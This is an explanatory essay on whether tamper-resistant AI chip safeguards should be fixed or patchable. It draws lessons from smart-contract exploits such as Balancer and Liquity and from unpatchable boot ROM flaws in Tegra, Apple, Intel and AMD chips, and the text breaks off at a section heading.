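# Fixed or Patchable: Immutability and Upgradeability in Tamper-Resistant AI Chip Controls

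## AI chip safeguards, smart contracts and the choice between fixing and patching

Companies train and run large AI models on AI chips, which are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs) and similar accelerators. The United States restricts sales of the most advanced ones to China, but once a chip has left the seller, neither the seller nor the regulator has a good way of knowing where it is or what it computes. One proposed remedy is an on-chip safeguard, a function inside an AI chip or its board that verifies, reports or limits the chip's use.

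Designers of such a safeguard must decide how much of it can change after the chip ships. Code is immutable, or fixed, when nobody, including the maker, can change it after release. It is upgradeable, or patchable, when whoever holds a defined authority can still change it.

Blockchain developers have faced the same decision in public since 2016. A blockchain is a shared ledger that many independent computers keep synchronized, and some blockchains run programs, called smart contracts, that hold large sums of money. Anyone can read the code and look up the losses, which makes the record useful to chip designers. "On-chip", which refers to a function inside a piece of hardware, is easily confused with "on-chain", which refers to code or data on a blockchain. The chip safeguards described below do not run on a blockchain, and smart contracts do not need AI chips.

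### What an on-chip safeguard would do

Checking location is the most modest of the proposed functions and the closest to becoming law. In the version that uses network "pings", a server at a known location sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a private key that only it holds and returns it, and the server measures the round-trip time. Because no signal travels faster than light, a round-trip time t means the chip is at most ct/2 away, where c is the speed of light. A reply within one millisecond proves that the chip is no more than 150 kilometres away. Real networks are slower than light, which loosens the bound, but delay can only make a chip seem farther away than it is.

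A second function is attestation, in which a device signs a statement about its identity and software. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) proposed extending it to what the chip has been doing. Each chip would count the arithmetic operations it performed in training a model, and the chips would combine their counts into a single claim that the training took fewer than a stated number of operations. An outsider could check the claim without learning the exact figure or anything else about the model. The chips could also use the count to enforce a limit, stopping once it passed a threshold. Or they could require an operating license, a signed, expiring permission without which a chip stops or restricts its work. The license might be required only for computations above a certain size.

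The more a safeguard does without human involvement, the more important it is to be able to correct it. If a reporting function has a fault, someone receives a wrong report and may or may not act on it. A faulty enforcement function can halt a compliant data center or allow a forbidden computation with no person in between to notice.

A chip also cannot detect how people use its output. Petrie and colleagues gave the example of searching a computer system for weaknesses, which involves the same computation whether the person who ordered it intends to repair the weaknesses or exploit them.

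All of this depends on tamper resistance, because an on-chip safeguard has to hold up against the chip's owner, who may be the adversary. The owner has the device in hand, with as much time, equipment and expert help as money can buy. Ordinary computer security usually protects the owner from outsiders, as a bank's servers do. A signed location report can be trusted only if the signing key stays secret, since an owner who extracted the key could have another machine sign in the chip's name. Petrie and colleagues wanted states to rely on these devices to check on one another, so they required the devices to resist tampering by a state.

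### The flexHEG design in outline

The report proposes the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, which puts an AI chip and a second processor together inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. David "davidad" Dalrymple, one of the four authors, had the original idea, and the British research agency ARIA commissioned the report.

The second processor, the guarantee processor, sits between the AI chip and the outside world. It can read the data and instructions that pass in and out, as well as part of the AI chip's internal state. It also encrypts and signs what leaves the enclosure, so that one flexHEG can verify messages from another and thousands of them can support a joint claim about a large training run. The enclosure also contains the AI chip's memory, and several AI chips could share one enclosure and guarantee processor.

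Sensors in the enclosure detect attempts to open or interfere with it. When they trigger, the device wipes the secrets on both processors, including the private key, so nobody has reason to trust anything it signs afterwards. The tamper response could optionally also blow many microscopic fuses on the AI chip to disable it permanently.

Petrie and colleagues specified in a footnote that tamper detection and response should be entirely self-contained and separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could trigger them remotely. Chip makers and buyers both fear a remote off-switch, and this separation means that no message or update can reach the tamper response, the device's most destructive function.

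The rest of the design is meant to change. The guarantee processor runs firmware, the low-level code that operates a device's components, and that firmware may enforce a ruleset, the set of rules currently in force on the device. A flexHEG with no ruleset only verifies claims. The power to change a ruleset could belong to anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states, and the device could be designed to stop working without regular firmware updates. Petrie and colleagues wanted this flexibility because they expected both the technology and its risks to change faster than treaties do.

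They acknowledged that physical security of this standard, and the verification protocols to go with it, could take several years to develop. Every party would have to be able to inspect the design and trust the supply chain. They also conceded that a worldwide system for controlling computation would have "significant potential for abuse". Their main protection against abuse was to require several major states to approve every rule. That protection depends on who may update the device, and better sensors would not strengthen it.

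### Smart contracts

A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain that runs as written and often holds money. A simple one might keep a buyer's payment and release it to the seller automatically, without a clerk, once the buyer confirms delivery.

A developer publishes a contract on Ethereum, the best-known blockchain of this type, by sending the finished code to the network in a transaction. Every computer that keeps a full copy of the ledger records the code at a new address. When somebody calls the contract, all of these computers run the code on the same inputs and should get the same result. Running the contract can change its data, such as who owns how much, but not its code, because the network's rules provide no command for editing code in place. A participant could alter the copy on their own machine, but that machine would compute different results and the others would reject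 them.

A smart contract's code is permanent because many copies of it must agree, whereas a chip's fixed code is formed as part of the silicon. The owner of an AI chip also has sole possession of the hardware, while no user of a smart contract has sole possession of the machines that run it. Chip designers can therefore learn a good deal from smart contracts about flawed code and misused authority, but very little about tamper-resistant enclosures.

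A developer who finds a mistake can publish a corrected contract at a new address. The old contract keeps running and keeps any money in it, and users have to learn about the problem and move to the new one.

### The dilemma

Suppose a chip has to stop when a training run passes a set number of operations. A year after release, someone finds that the counter leaves out one type of arithmetic.

If the counting code is fixed, every chip already sold will miscount for the rest of its working life. The maker can correct the next model, but for existing chips the regulator can only rely on inspections or try to get the hardware replaced. If the code is patchable, the maker can send out a corrected counter within weeks. But anyone who can install updates could also install a counter that always reads zero, including a thief with the signing key or the maker under pressure from a customer or a government.

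The power to update a safeguard could also be used to tighten it. A company that bought chips under a generous limit might later face a strict one. Owners therefore have reason to distrust this power, as do regulators, who risk seeing it used to loosen the safeguard.

If a smart contract for lending miscalculates interest and nobody can change its code, it will go on doing so for as long as people use it. But an administrator who can change the code to correct the error can also change it to send themselves all the deposits.

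Designers have found several ways to restrict an update power without abolishing it, and each costs something in the ability to repair:

- *k-of-n approval* means that a change needs valid signatures from at least k of n named parties. Blockchain users call the arrangement a multisig. One stolen key is no longer enough, but an urgent repair has to wait for the signers.
- A *timelock* is an enforced wait between the approval of a change and its taking effect. People can object or leave in the meantime, and the flaw stays open in the meantime as well.
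- A *version counter* is a stored number that can only rise and that blocks older firmware. It stops anyone from bringing back a version with a known flaw, and it also stops the maker from retreating to the old version when a new one turns out worse.
- A *one-way rule* may change in one direction only, for example toward more permission. Owners gain a promise that later officials cannot take back, and those officials lose the option of tightening the rule if they turn out to need it.

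### Immutability belongs to a layer

The code in a real device or contract has several parts, which the example treats as one. The first code a chip runs is its boot ROM, which is fixed at manufacture. The boot ROM is part of the root of trust, the fixed code and keys that all later checks on the device depend on. One of those checks is secure boot, which confirms that firmware has an authorized signature before it may run. The firmware can be replaced, and so can any ruleset it enforces. A flexHEG might also keep a baseline ruleset beneath the replaceable rules, as a restrictive fallback that nobody can ever revoke.

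Many smart contracts have a similar structure. Users interact with a proxy, a permanent contract that holds the data and the money. The proxy runs the code of a second contract, called the implementation, and an administrator can switch the proxy to a different implementation. The behavior users see can therefore change suddenly, even though the code at each address stays as its developer published it.

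| Layer | AI chip | Blockchain | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Boot ROM and root of trust | The network's own rules | On the chip, nobody; on the blockchain, its participants, if enough of them adopt new software |
| Main program | Firmware | Implementation behind a proxy | Whoever holds the signing keys or the administrator's role |
| Settings | Ruleset | Stored values such as fees or limits | Whoever the layer above names |

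Describing a chip or a contract as "immutable" is of little use without specifying which layer cannot be changed. If a boot ROM cannot be altered but accepts any firmware signed by one company, that company still controls nearly everything the device does. A contract with no administrator may still rely on prices that an outside firm supplies. People can also usually avoid the fixed layer altogether. Petrie and colleagues acknowledged that a state able to make its own chips could gradually leave a flexHEG agreement by producing chips without the mechanism, much as users of a fixed contract can move their money to another one.

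### Where chip controls stand in December 2026

The safeguards in use so far are software and general-purpose security features. Some GPUs offer confidential computing, which encrypts data while the chip works on it and includes attestation. It is meant to protect the customer's data and models, though Petrie and colleagues saw it as a base for wider verification. In December 2025, Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, announced Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring tool that customers use to track the performance of their chips across data centers. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reported that the tool covers more than 100,000 data-center GPUs and combines server data with communication delays to judge whether chips are where they should be.

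On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced an expansion of its export-control compliance programs. The company will require "neoclouds" (newer cloud firms that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its free Fleet Intelligence tool, according to Martin (2026) in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reported that Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement. Earlier in November, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a report that cloud providers in Southeast Asia must join a monitoring program to qualify as official Nvidia partners.

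The tool is in service, but the obligation on overseas clouds has so far only been announced. That obligation is also commercial. Operators will run the software because Nvidia requires it, which binds them much less than a function in the silicon that they cannot remove.

The flexHEG is at a far earlier stage. Petrie and colleagues published a design and a research program, with no working device. They named two existing open-source designs for security hardware, OpenTitan and Caliptra, as possible starting points for the guarantee processor. They suggested that an early version might use a server's network card as that processor and rely on locks, seals and cameras instead of a purpose-built enclosure. They also pointed out that no standard existed for tamper protection suited to AI chips. The pieces of a prototype exist, but the least advanced is the enclosure, which is needed to make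 the others trustworthy.

The main legislative proposal is the Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. According to the terms quoted in Rehman (2026), *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, the Secretary of Commerce would have a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that go abroad, so that it can be reliably verified whether they have been diverted. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and periodic on-site audits would qualify. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objected that inspections on a predictable schedule give smugglers time to move chips, and that the deadlines are too long.

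But new chips generally take longer than a year to develop, so the deadline favors inspections and software over new chip designs. The committee's text also pointed the Secretary to techniques already feasible on the day of enactment. The first mandated checks would therefore probably be patchable, whether or not that was the better design.

Whether the mandate is feasible has been openly disputed. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and cosponsor, gave a different account in a November 12 interview with MIT Technology Review, which Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) summarized. Foster recalled that in technical discussions Nvidia's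 representatives had said "yeah, of course we can do this." They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked for confirmation. Foster was recalling a private conversation and has an interest in passing the bill, but his account fits with Nvidia's decision, less than three weeks later, to impose location checks of its own. It does not show that the requirements have been tested, since a company can know how to build a check without knowing how well it will hold up against smugglers.

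House Speaker Mike Johnson then spoke of a growing consensus on limiting chip exports to China, Reuters reported in a story carried by The Korea Times, *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). On December 3 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, came out in support of the chip bills. Politico reported the change, and Political Wire relayed it in *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott's was the last approval the sponsors needed to attach the bills to the annual defense bill. Faisal also wrote that the Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring.

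The House text of that bill, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated December 8 and includes the Chip Security Act and two other export-control measures. On December 9, The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that Congress was on track to pass the package within days.

The most careful public assessment of location checks is *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compared the available methods on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. They preferred a centralized ping-based system, with physical inspections to follow up its leads. They said the system would make smuggling more expensive and that its own cost would be "feasible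 but non-trivial", but warned that its shortcomings are significant and have had too little attention.

Accuracy is one of those shortcomings. Voltgrid News reported CSET's figure as about 20 miles at best. That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not always Singapore from the Malaysian city across the strait, and it is too coarse to identify a building.

CSET recommended that a third party, certified by the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest. Under Nvidia's arrangement, by contrast, the company that sells the chips also supplies the tool that checks on its customers. CSET also advised regulators to let each responsible company choose its own method at first, and to decide whether to mandate one only after a testing period. If a particular location check were hard-wired into chips before those tests finished, any flaws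 the tests later found in it could not be fixed on those chips.

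## Smart contracts that nobody can change

Before depositing money in a fixed smart contract, a person can find out what the contract will do with it, and those terms will not change, whatever happens to the developer or the developer's keys. Most users never read the code, but they can rely on auditors (specialists who look for flaws) because the contract keeps running the same code the auditors inspected.

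If nobody can change a contract, nobody can misuse the power to upgrade it. *The Dark Side of Upgrades* (Wang, He et al., 2025) collected 37 security incidents connected with contract upgrades. In 14 of them, somebody used the upgrade power to insert malicious code, and the losses came to $115 million.

Most contracts on Ethereum are fixed. Qasse, Hamdaqa and Jónsson (2024), in *Immutable in Principle, Upgradeable by Design*, examined more than 44 million of them and found an upgrade mechanism in about 3%. That figure may be too low, since they searched for recognized designs. Wang and colleagues, who traced what contracts did on the ledger, found that only 30% of those that had actually been upgraded followed the two proxy standards they checked. The number of contracts is also a poor guide to where the money is, because about 90% of the contracts whose activity Qasse and colleagues measured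 had only one transaction, usually the one that created them.

Permanence guarantees that code stays the same, which is useful only if the code was right to begin with. *SoK* (Rezaei, Eshghie and colleagues, 2025) covers 50 of the most severe attacks on Ethereum and related networks between 2022 and early 2025, with combined losses of $1.09 billion. It excludes attacks that involved only a stolen key. Ordinary coding weaknesses were the root cause of 28% of the attacks. Unsound design, failures of governance and upkeep, and dependence on outside systems were each the root cause of 24%.

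Making the code unchangeable would help mainly with problems of governance and upkeep, including botched upgrades, but it would not protect against a bad design. The lending service Euler Finance lost $197 million in four minutes in March 2023, and according to Rezaei and colleagues, its code executed exactly as intended. An auditor could have confirmed that the code matched the design without noticing that the design was unsafe.

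### Balancer V2

Balancer is an exchange made of smart contracts. Users deposit tokens in shared pools and earn fees when traders swap tokens with the pools. On November 3, 2025, attackers drained more than $100 million from Balancer's second version, V2, on nine blockchains, according to Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025). Balancer's post-mortem put the loss at $121.1 million, as AMBCrypto's *Balancer recovers $45.7M after $121M hack* reported, and The Block's *Balancer Labs to shut down after $128 million exploit* (2026) put it at over $128 million.

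The cause was a rounding error. Contracts calculate in whole units, so they have to round fractions, and Balancer's code rounded in the wrong direction in some calculations. Each error was tiny, but attackers found a way to profit from them.

Balancer had paid for plenty of security reviews. OpenZeppelin, a security firm, by its own account audited earlier versions of the code, before the flaw was introduced (Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues, 2025). Trail of Bits, another firm, began its reviews in April 2021, when the flaw was still absent, and found several similar rounding problems. In October 2021 it found the flaw in a related type of pool but could not establish whether anyone could exploit it there, so it recorded the severity as "undetermined" and recommended more testing. In September 2022 it reviewed the Composable Stable Pools, the type that attackers later drained, but the agreed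 scope excluded the shared mathematical code that contained the flaw.

The October 2021 finding shows that somebody noticed the flaw within about six months, although the Cryptonomist's *How Balancer V3 turns a critical exploit into a new standard* (2026) stated that it had existed for more than four years before anyone noticed it. It took four years to discover how much money the flaw could yield. Developers can come back to a finding of unknown severity if the code is patchable, but if the code is about to become permanent, they need to fix the flaw before release, however unlikely the danger looks.

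Balancer's developers could pause pools in an emergency, but their power over each pool expired after a set period. According to Rekt's *Balancer*, an account from a site that chronicles cryptocurrency thefts, automated emergency controls took effect on every affected network within 20 minutes of the first alert. A minute later, all the pausable pools in v6, the newest generation, were frozen. The pause periods for the older v5 pools had run out, so the attackers went on emptying them. ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news outlet, also reported that the v5 pools took the main damage and that the pause spared the v6 pools from extensive losses.

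The older pools needed protection most here, although an expiring pause is based on the assumption that pools need less protection as they age. The pause stopped the losses while people decided what to do, but the flaw remained in the frozen v6 pools.

Some of the stolen money came back, by several routes:

- Berachain, one of the smaller blockchains affected, stopped altogether. Its validators, the operators whose computers maintain the ledger, halted the network about two hours after the attack began. They then adopted a hard fork, a change to the network's own rules, which recovered $12.8 million, as AMBCrypto reported.
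- StakeWise, whose tokens were among those stolen, recovered about $19.7 million in an operation of its own.
- Outside volunteers rescued about $3.9 million. Balancer had agreed in advance to pay such rescuers 10% of what they returned, up to $1 million per rescue, if they gave their legal names. Some on the Arbitrum network preferred to stay anonymous and forgo the reward.
- Balancer and the security firm Certora moved another $4.1 million out of pools that were at risk but that no attacker had yet reached.

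Balancer says these and other efforts protected or recovered $45.7 million, or 38% of the total. Berachain's validators could not change the Balancer contracts, so they changed the ledger beneath them, which meant stopping every other application on the network. This works only if the network's operators are few enough, or united enough, to agree within hours.

In *Distribution of Rescued Funds from Balancer v2 November 3rd 2025 Attacks*, Xeonus and 0xDanko proposed to Balancer's token holders that money rescued from a pool should go only to that pool's depositors. Users then asked about two drained pools whose depositors would get nothing because nobody had recovered any of their money. One of the proposal's drafters expected that much of the rescued money would never be claimed, because the pools were so old that many depositors had probably stopped paying attention. Goverland, a site that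 tracks token-holder votes, lists the proposal as failed.

Balancer's total deposits fell by 58% after the attack, from $443 million to $186 million, because of both theft and withdrawals. In March 2026 Balancer Labs, the company behind the exchange, announced it was winding down, though The Block reported that the exchange itself would continue in a leaner form. Balancer's newer version, V3, did not have the flaw.

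### Liquity V2

Liquity lends a digital dollar called BOLD to borrowers who lock up cryptocurrency as security. Its developers chose to make the second version, V2, immutable. According to Liquity's documentation, token holders can vote only on how to distribute a quarter of the system's revenue as incentives. When a flaw turned up early in 2025, the team therefore could not pause or patch the system. Liquity's *V2 Redeployment Updates* (2025) records what the team did instead.

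On February 12 the team learned of a possible problem in the Stability Pools, where people deposit BOLD to earn a return, and that day it advised depositors to withdraw their money while it investigated. It confirmed the flaw a day later. As far as it knew, nobody had lost anything and the rest of the system was sound. By February 18 it was warning depositors that they could lose their funds because of the flaw and should act at once. It also asked borrowers to repay their loans and holders of BOLD to sell, since the existing contracts would become a "legacy protocol" and a corrected copy would replace them.

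The team first planned to release the new contracts in mid-March, but postponed the release to hold an open competition for finding flaws, because the new version would be just as permanent as the old one. More than 800 researchers took part over five weeks, two security firms checked the code again, and the new version went live on May 19, 96 days after the first warning. Other teams that had copied the V2 code into systems they could still change did not have to wait for the competition, because they could apply any corrections from it later.

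The episode turned out about as well as could be expected for a flaw in fixed code. Somebody reported the problem before anyone exploited it, the depositors were free to leave, and the team was still there to build a replacement. But every user had to move individually, and for three months there was no sound version to move to. Liquity's depositors wanted to leave, whereas the owner of an AI chip who benefited from a flaw in its safeguard would not want to replace it.

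### Tornado Cash and the failure of an assumption

The flaws in Balancer and Liquity were in the code from the start. On December 6, 2026, the Ethereum Foundation, a nonprofit that supports Ethereum's development, warned of a danger that comes more from the mathematics the code relies on.

Tornado Cash is a set of contracts that hides the trail of cryptocurrency payments by mixing many people's deposits. To withdraw, a user supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that they made a deposit without revealing which one. These proofs depend on an elliptic curve called BN254, a mathematical structure that is supposed to make them infeasible to forge. White's *Assume it's cooked* reports that researchers at the foundation wrote that the curve "should now be treated as insecure". Justin Drake wrote separately that there was a "material chance" that somebody could drain Tornado Cash for far less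 money than it holds.

That money came to about $491 million at the time of the warning. Nobody can change Tornado Cash's contracts, so the foundation could only urge users to withdraw over the following weeks, without panic. Two other privacy tools that use the same curve, Railgun and Privacy Pools, held about $87 million and $9 million. *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak* (Abrams, 2026) reports that, according to the foundation, Ethereum itself and ordinary wallets are safe.

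The foundation warned of a weakness but did not report a theft. It also withheld the nature of the weakness and the cost of an attack, so outsiders cannot easily judge the danger. Its secrecy is understandable. The maker of a patchable system can usually fix a flaw quietly and explain it later, but the maker of a fixed contract can only warn users, and any public warning also shows attackers where to look. Liquity faced the same problem. It planned to wait about a month after telling depositors to leave before publishing its corrected code, which would show where the mistake had been.

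Even a contract that does exactly what its developers intended becomes unsafe if the cryptography it relies on is broken, and an audit of the contract's own logic would not have caught the problem.

### Whether survival is evidence of safety

Defenders of fixed code often point to systems that have run for years without trouble, such as Liquity's first version, which has been immutable since its launch in April 2021. Three Sigma's *Liquity V2* said that the first version had "functioned seamlessly". Three Sigma is a security firm, and it was writing an enthusiastic introduction to Liquity's next product, so its praise is hardly independent. Still, Liquity has kept the first version running alongside the second and calls it "battle-tested".

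The reasoning behind that phrase is sensible but limited. Anyone who can break a contract that holds a great deal of money stands to profit, and the code is public, so somebody would probably have found any serious flaw by now. Wang and colleagues similarly asserted in their introduction that people tend to discover and exploit vulnerabilities in immutable contracts shortly after deployment. Their 37 incidents are not evidence for or against this, because all of them involved upgrades.

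How much survival proves depends on how quickly people find flaws of the relevant type. Let p be the chance that a contract had a serious flaw at release, and h the average rate per year at which attackers discover such a flaw if it exists. The chance that an existing flaw stays hidden for t years is then e^(−ht). After t quiet years, the chance that the contract has a flaw is

p·e^(−ht) / (1 − p + p·e^(−ht)).

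Suppose that p is 50% and four years have passed. If attackers take two years on average to find such a flaw (h = 0.5), the chance that one remains has fallen to about 12%. If they take 20 years on average (h = 0.05), it has fallen only to about 45%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a long quiet period can be strong evidence against obvious mistakes and almost no evidence against obscure ones.

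The formula also treats h as constant, but for Balancer's flaw it changed over time. Trail of Bits recalled that the biggest thefts of 2021 came from stolen keys, compromised websites and poor access controls. Few people then considered rounding errors a serious threat. In 2023 attackers used a rounding error to empty the lending service Hundred Finance, and others reused the same vulnerability against several more services, including Sonne Finance in 2024. As easy targets became scarce, attackers turned to subtler arithmetic errors. Balancer's quiet first years were therefore poor evidence that its rounding was safe, because hardly anyone was looking for such errors.

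Trail of Bits sells audits and has a commercial reason to stress that threats are growing. But it also described how its own standards had risen. In 2021 it rated the arithmetic in Balancer's related pools "Moderate". That code stayed the same, but Trail of Bits now gives the lower rating "Weak" to any code without a comprehensive approach to rounding.

In October 2025, Balancer V2's pools and Liquity's first version would have looked much alike to an outside observer. Both used code from 2021, and neither had suffered a catastrophe of this kind. A month later, Balancer V2's pools had lost over $100 million. Liquity's first version may well be sound, but its age does not distinguish it from Balancer V2.

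Anything that makes flaws easier to find raises h for every published contract at once, including those that nobody has examined for years. Automated testing tools have done this for some time, and AI systems that can read and test code do it too. Owners of patchable systems can use the same tools to find and repair their flaws before attackers find them. If a defender finds a flaw in a fixed contract, the best possible outcome is an orderly withdrawal.

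Developers can still limit the damage in advance. Trail of Bits recommended secondary controls for types of flaws nobody has recognized yet, such as a cap on how fast money can leave a contract. A developer can write such a cap into fixed code, and it needs no administrator. But it would also slow depositors' withdrawals in a case like Liquity's or Tornado Cash's, where the safest thing for them is to get out quickly.

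Survival would be even weaker evidence that a fixed safeguard on an AI chip works. A theft from a smart contract appears on a public ledger, and the victims notice that their money is gone. A chip owner who found a way around a compute limit would leave no such trace and would have good reason to keep quiet, so several years without a reported failure could mean either that the safeguard works or that people are bypassing it undetected.

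## Boot code and keys fixed in silicon

Even an updatable chip has a fixed boot ROM, so a mistake in that code is as permanent as a mistake in one of Liquity's smart contracts. Researchers have found serious flaws in the boot ROMs of phones, games consoles and laptops. These devices are a closer comparison to AI chips than smart contracts are, because their owners had physical possession of them.

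### The chain of trust

When a chip powers on, its processor first runs the code in the boot ROM, which fetches the first piece of firmware from rewritable memory. The firmware comes with a digital signature and a public key. The maker produced the signature with a private key, which it keeps secret, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.

The ROM code then computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of the public key and compares it with a fingerprint that the maker stored in the chip's fuses, which cannot be restored once blown. A forger could attach a different key, but its fingerprint would not match. If the fingerprints match, the ROM code uses the key to check the signature on the firmware, and starts the firmware only if the signature is valid. The firmware checks the next program in the same way, and so on up the chain.

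Suppose the chain has four stages, with the boot ROM as stage 1. If stage 3 has a flaw, the maker signs a corrected version and stage 2 accepts it. A version counter can then stop anyone from putting the old version back. But if stage 1 has a flaw, no earlier stage can load a correction. Whoever gains control of stage 1 can start any firmware, and that firmware can skip the later checks or report that they succeeded. An operation counter or location check that runs in firmware is therefore only as trustworthy as the boot ROM.

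Making the boot ROM rewritable would not solve this, because some other code would have to decide which rewrites to accept, and that code would become the first link. In May 2019 Cisco (2019) disclosed a flaw in network equipment whose secure boot relied on a rewritable component. An attacker who already had high-level access could tamper with the boot check and, in some circumstances, start malicious software. They could also leave the device unusable until its hardware was replaced. But Cisco could fix the flaw with software updates.

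In *Is Hardware More Secure than Software?*, Zhao and Lie (2020) attributed hardware's good reputation to the fact that attackers cannot alter it without physical access and that it can observe and control all the software that runs on it. They also suggested that designers take more care over parts they cannot easily fix later. But they warned that much of what people call hardware is firmware, which stays unchanged only as long as some other component protects it.

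### Flaws that no update could remove

In 2018 researchers disclosed a flaw in the boot ROM of Nvidia's Tegra X1, the processor in the Nintendo Switch console. The US government's record, NVD's *CVE-2018-6242 Detail*, classes it as a buffer overflow, in which a program writes more data than its allotted space can hold. Anyone with physical access could run unverified code. One of the finders, quoted by SiliconANGLE (2018), said the maker could make small corrections to this ROM in the factory but none afterwards.

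Cisco, which used the processor in some of its products, issued an update that permanently disabled the recovery mode containing the flaw (Cisco, 2018). The faulty code stayed in the chip, but users could no longer reach it or use the recovery mode.

In 2019 a researcher published a memory-management flaw in the boot ROM of Apple's A5 to A11 chips, which are used in iPhones from the 4S to the X. Hatleback, Dormann and Manion, writing for the CERT Coordination Center, a clearing house for security flaws, found that only replacing the device guaranteed protection. In *Tethered jailbreaks are back* (2019), Trail of Bits urged journalists, activists and politicians to move to a phone with an A12 chip or later.

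In June 2026 the security firm Paradigm Shift published a different boot ROM flaw in the A12 and A13. MacRumors' *Apple's A12 and A13 Chips Facing New Unpatchable Exploit* (2026) reported that the A14 and later chips are unaffected. Trail of Bits' 2019 advice was sound at the time, but people who followed it and kept their phones now have another unpatchable flaw. The danger to most of them is small because an attacker needs the phone in hand, and TechRepublic's *New Apple Exploit Exposes Millions of iPhones Worldwide, No Software Fix Available* noted that the processor guarding users' data is a separate barrier.

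Intel's 2019 flaw was in its management engine, a small separate computer inside the chipset that authenticates other firmware. Researchers at the security firm Positive Technologies reported it to Intel, and the firm's *Unfixable vulnerability in Intel chipsets threatens users and content rightsholders* stated that most Intel chipsets of the previous five years had the flaw. An attacker could extract a chipset's key and forge its attestation, and nobody could detect the theft.

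Intel (2020) confirmed that the ROM in affected chipsets "does not have any patching mechanism". It fixed the flaw in newer chipsets' hardware and, for older ones, released firmware that blocks the known routes to the flaw. The firmware helps only while it stays installed, and four of the eight chipset families Intel listed had no hardware protection against someone physically restoring an older version.

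Yubico makes security keys for logging in to accounts and does not allow firmware updates on them. Yubico's *Security Advisory YSA-2024-03 Infineon ECDSA Private Key Recovery* (2024) explains that updates can introduce new vulnerabilities. heise online's *Yubikey cloning attack* notes that competitors such as Nitrokey allow updates. In April 2024 a researcher told Yubico that a cryptographic library from its supplier Infineon leaked information about private keys. Yubico began shipping keys with its own library a month later, but keys already sold kept the flaw. Yubico rated the risk as moderate, so it offered no general replacement program. It advised customers to keep hold of their keys and deregister any they lost.

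That advice does not help when the attacker is the owner, who already has the physical possession that the attacks on the Tegra, the iPhones and the security keys all require. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, want on-chip safeguards to withstand physical attacks by well-resourced opponents, potentially including states. A flaw that a manufacturer rates as moderate in a consumer device could therefore be critical in a safeguard. Unlike Cisco's and Intel's customers, such an owner would also have no reason to install an update that closes the route to the flaw.

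### A ROM flaw that AMD could repair

AMD's processors run microcode, low-level code that determines how they carry out instructions. In February 2025 AMD disclosed that the loader in ROM did not properly verify the signatures on microcode updates. Someone with administrator access could load malicious microcode and break the protection that confidential computing gives to a customer's data.

Although the flaw was in ROM, AMD could address it with an update because microcode can change how the processor checks later microcode. The correction has to load early each time the machine starts, so it must come with the BIOS, the start-up firmware that each computer's manufacturer supplies. AMD sent the first corrected packages to manufacturers in December 2024, before making the flaw public.

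The fix has been slow to reach every machine. Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026), published 14 months after AMD's disclosure, reported that a complete fix still depended on a BIOS update from each manufacturer. Without that update, a machine cannot load the newer microcode, so updated versions of Linux keep it on a microcode release from October 2025, and it misses every later microcode fix.

AMD also lets a customer's protected virtual machine confirm through attestation that the processor has the patch. For an AI chip, this check would matter as much as the patch itself, because a regulator could stop accepting reports from chips without the patch.

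AMD could make the repair because the chip's fixed code leaves part of the signature checking to code that AMD can replace. Chip designers can build this in deliberately, but anyone who can change how a chip checks signatures can also make it accept anything.

### How long a fixed flaw lasts

A flaw that no update can fix lasts until people stop using the chips. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) uses research by Epoch AI to estimate that AI chips stop being useful for frontier development 2.7 to 3.9 years after a newer generation launches. It adds a rough 1 to 4 years for changing all the leading chip designs, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years.

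They were estimating how long flexHEG chips would take to displace chips without the mechanism, but the same calculation applies to chips with a corrected boot ROM. Correcting a ROM should take less design work than adding a new security processor, so the lower figures seem more likely. The maker still has to manufacture the corrected chips, and customers have to buy enough of them that the old ones no longer matter.

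The estimate assumes that the world's stock of computing power keeps growing at its recent pace. Petrie and Aarne noted that old chips would stay useful longer if growth slowed. A chip no longer good enough for the largest training runs can still do plenty of other work. The countries that export controls target have particular reason to keep old chips running, because they cannot buy the newest ones.

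New chips can also inherit the flaw. The Apple flaw disclosed in 2019 was present in seven generations of chips, from A5 to A11. Replacing hardware on schedule removes a flaw only if the designers know about it or happen to change the code that contains it.

A chip can be replaced before its flaws are published. The first phones with the A12 went on sale in 2018, nearly eight years before Paradigm Shift published the chip's flaw. After a similar delay, an AI chip would have left frontier use before outsiders knew of the problem. That would limit the harm from published research, but not from an owner who had already found the flaw.

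### Signature schemes that age

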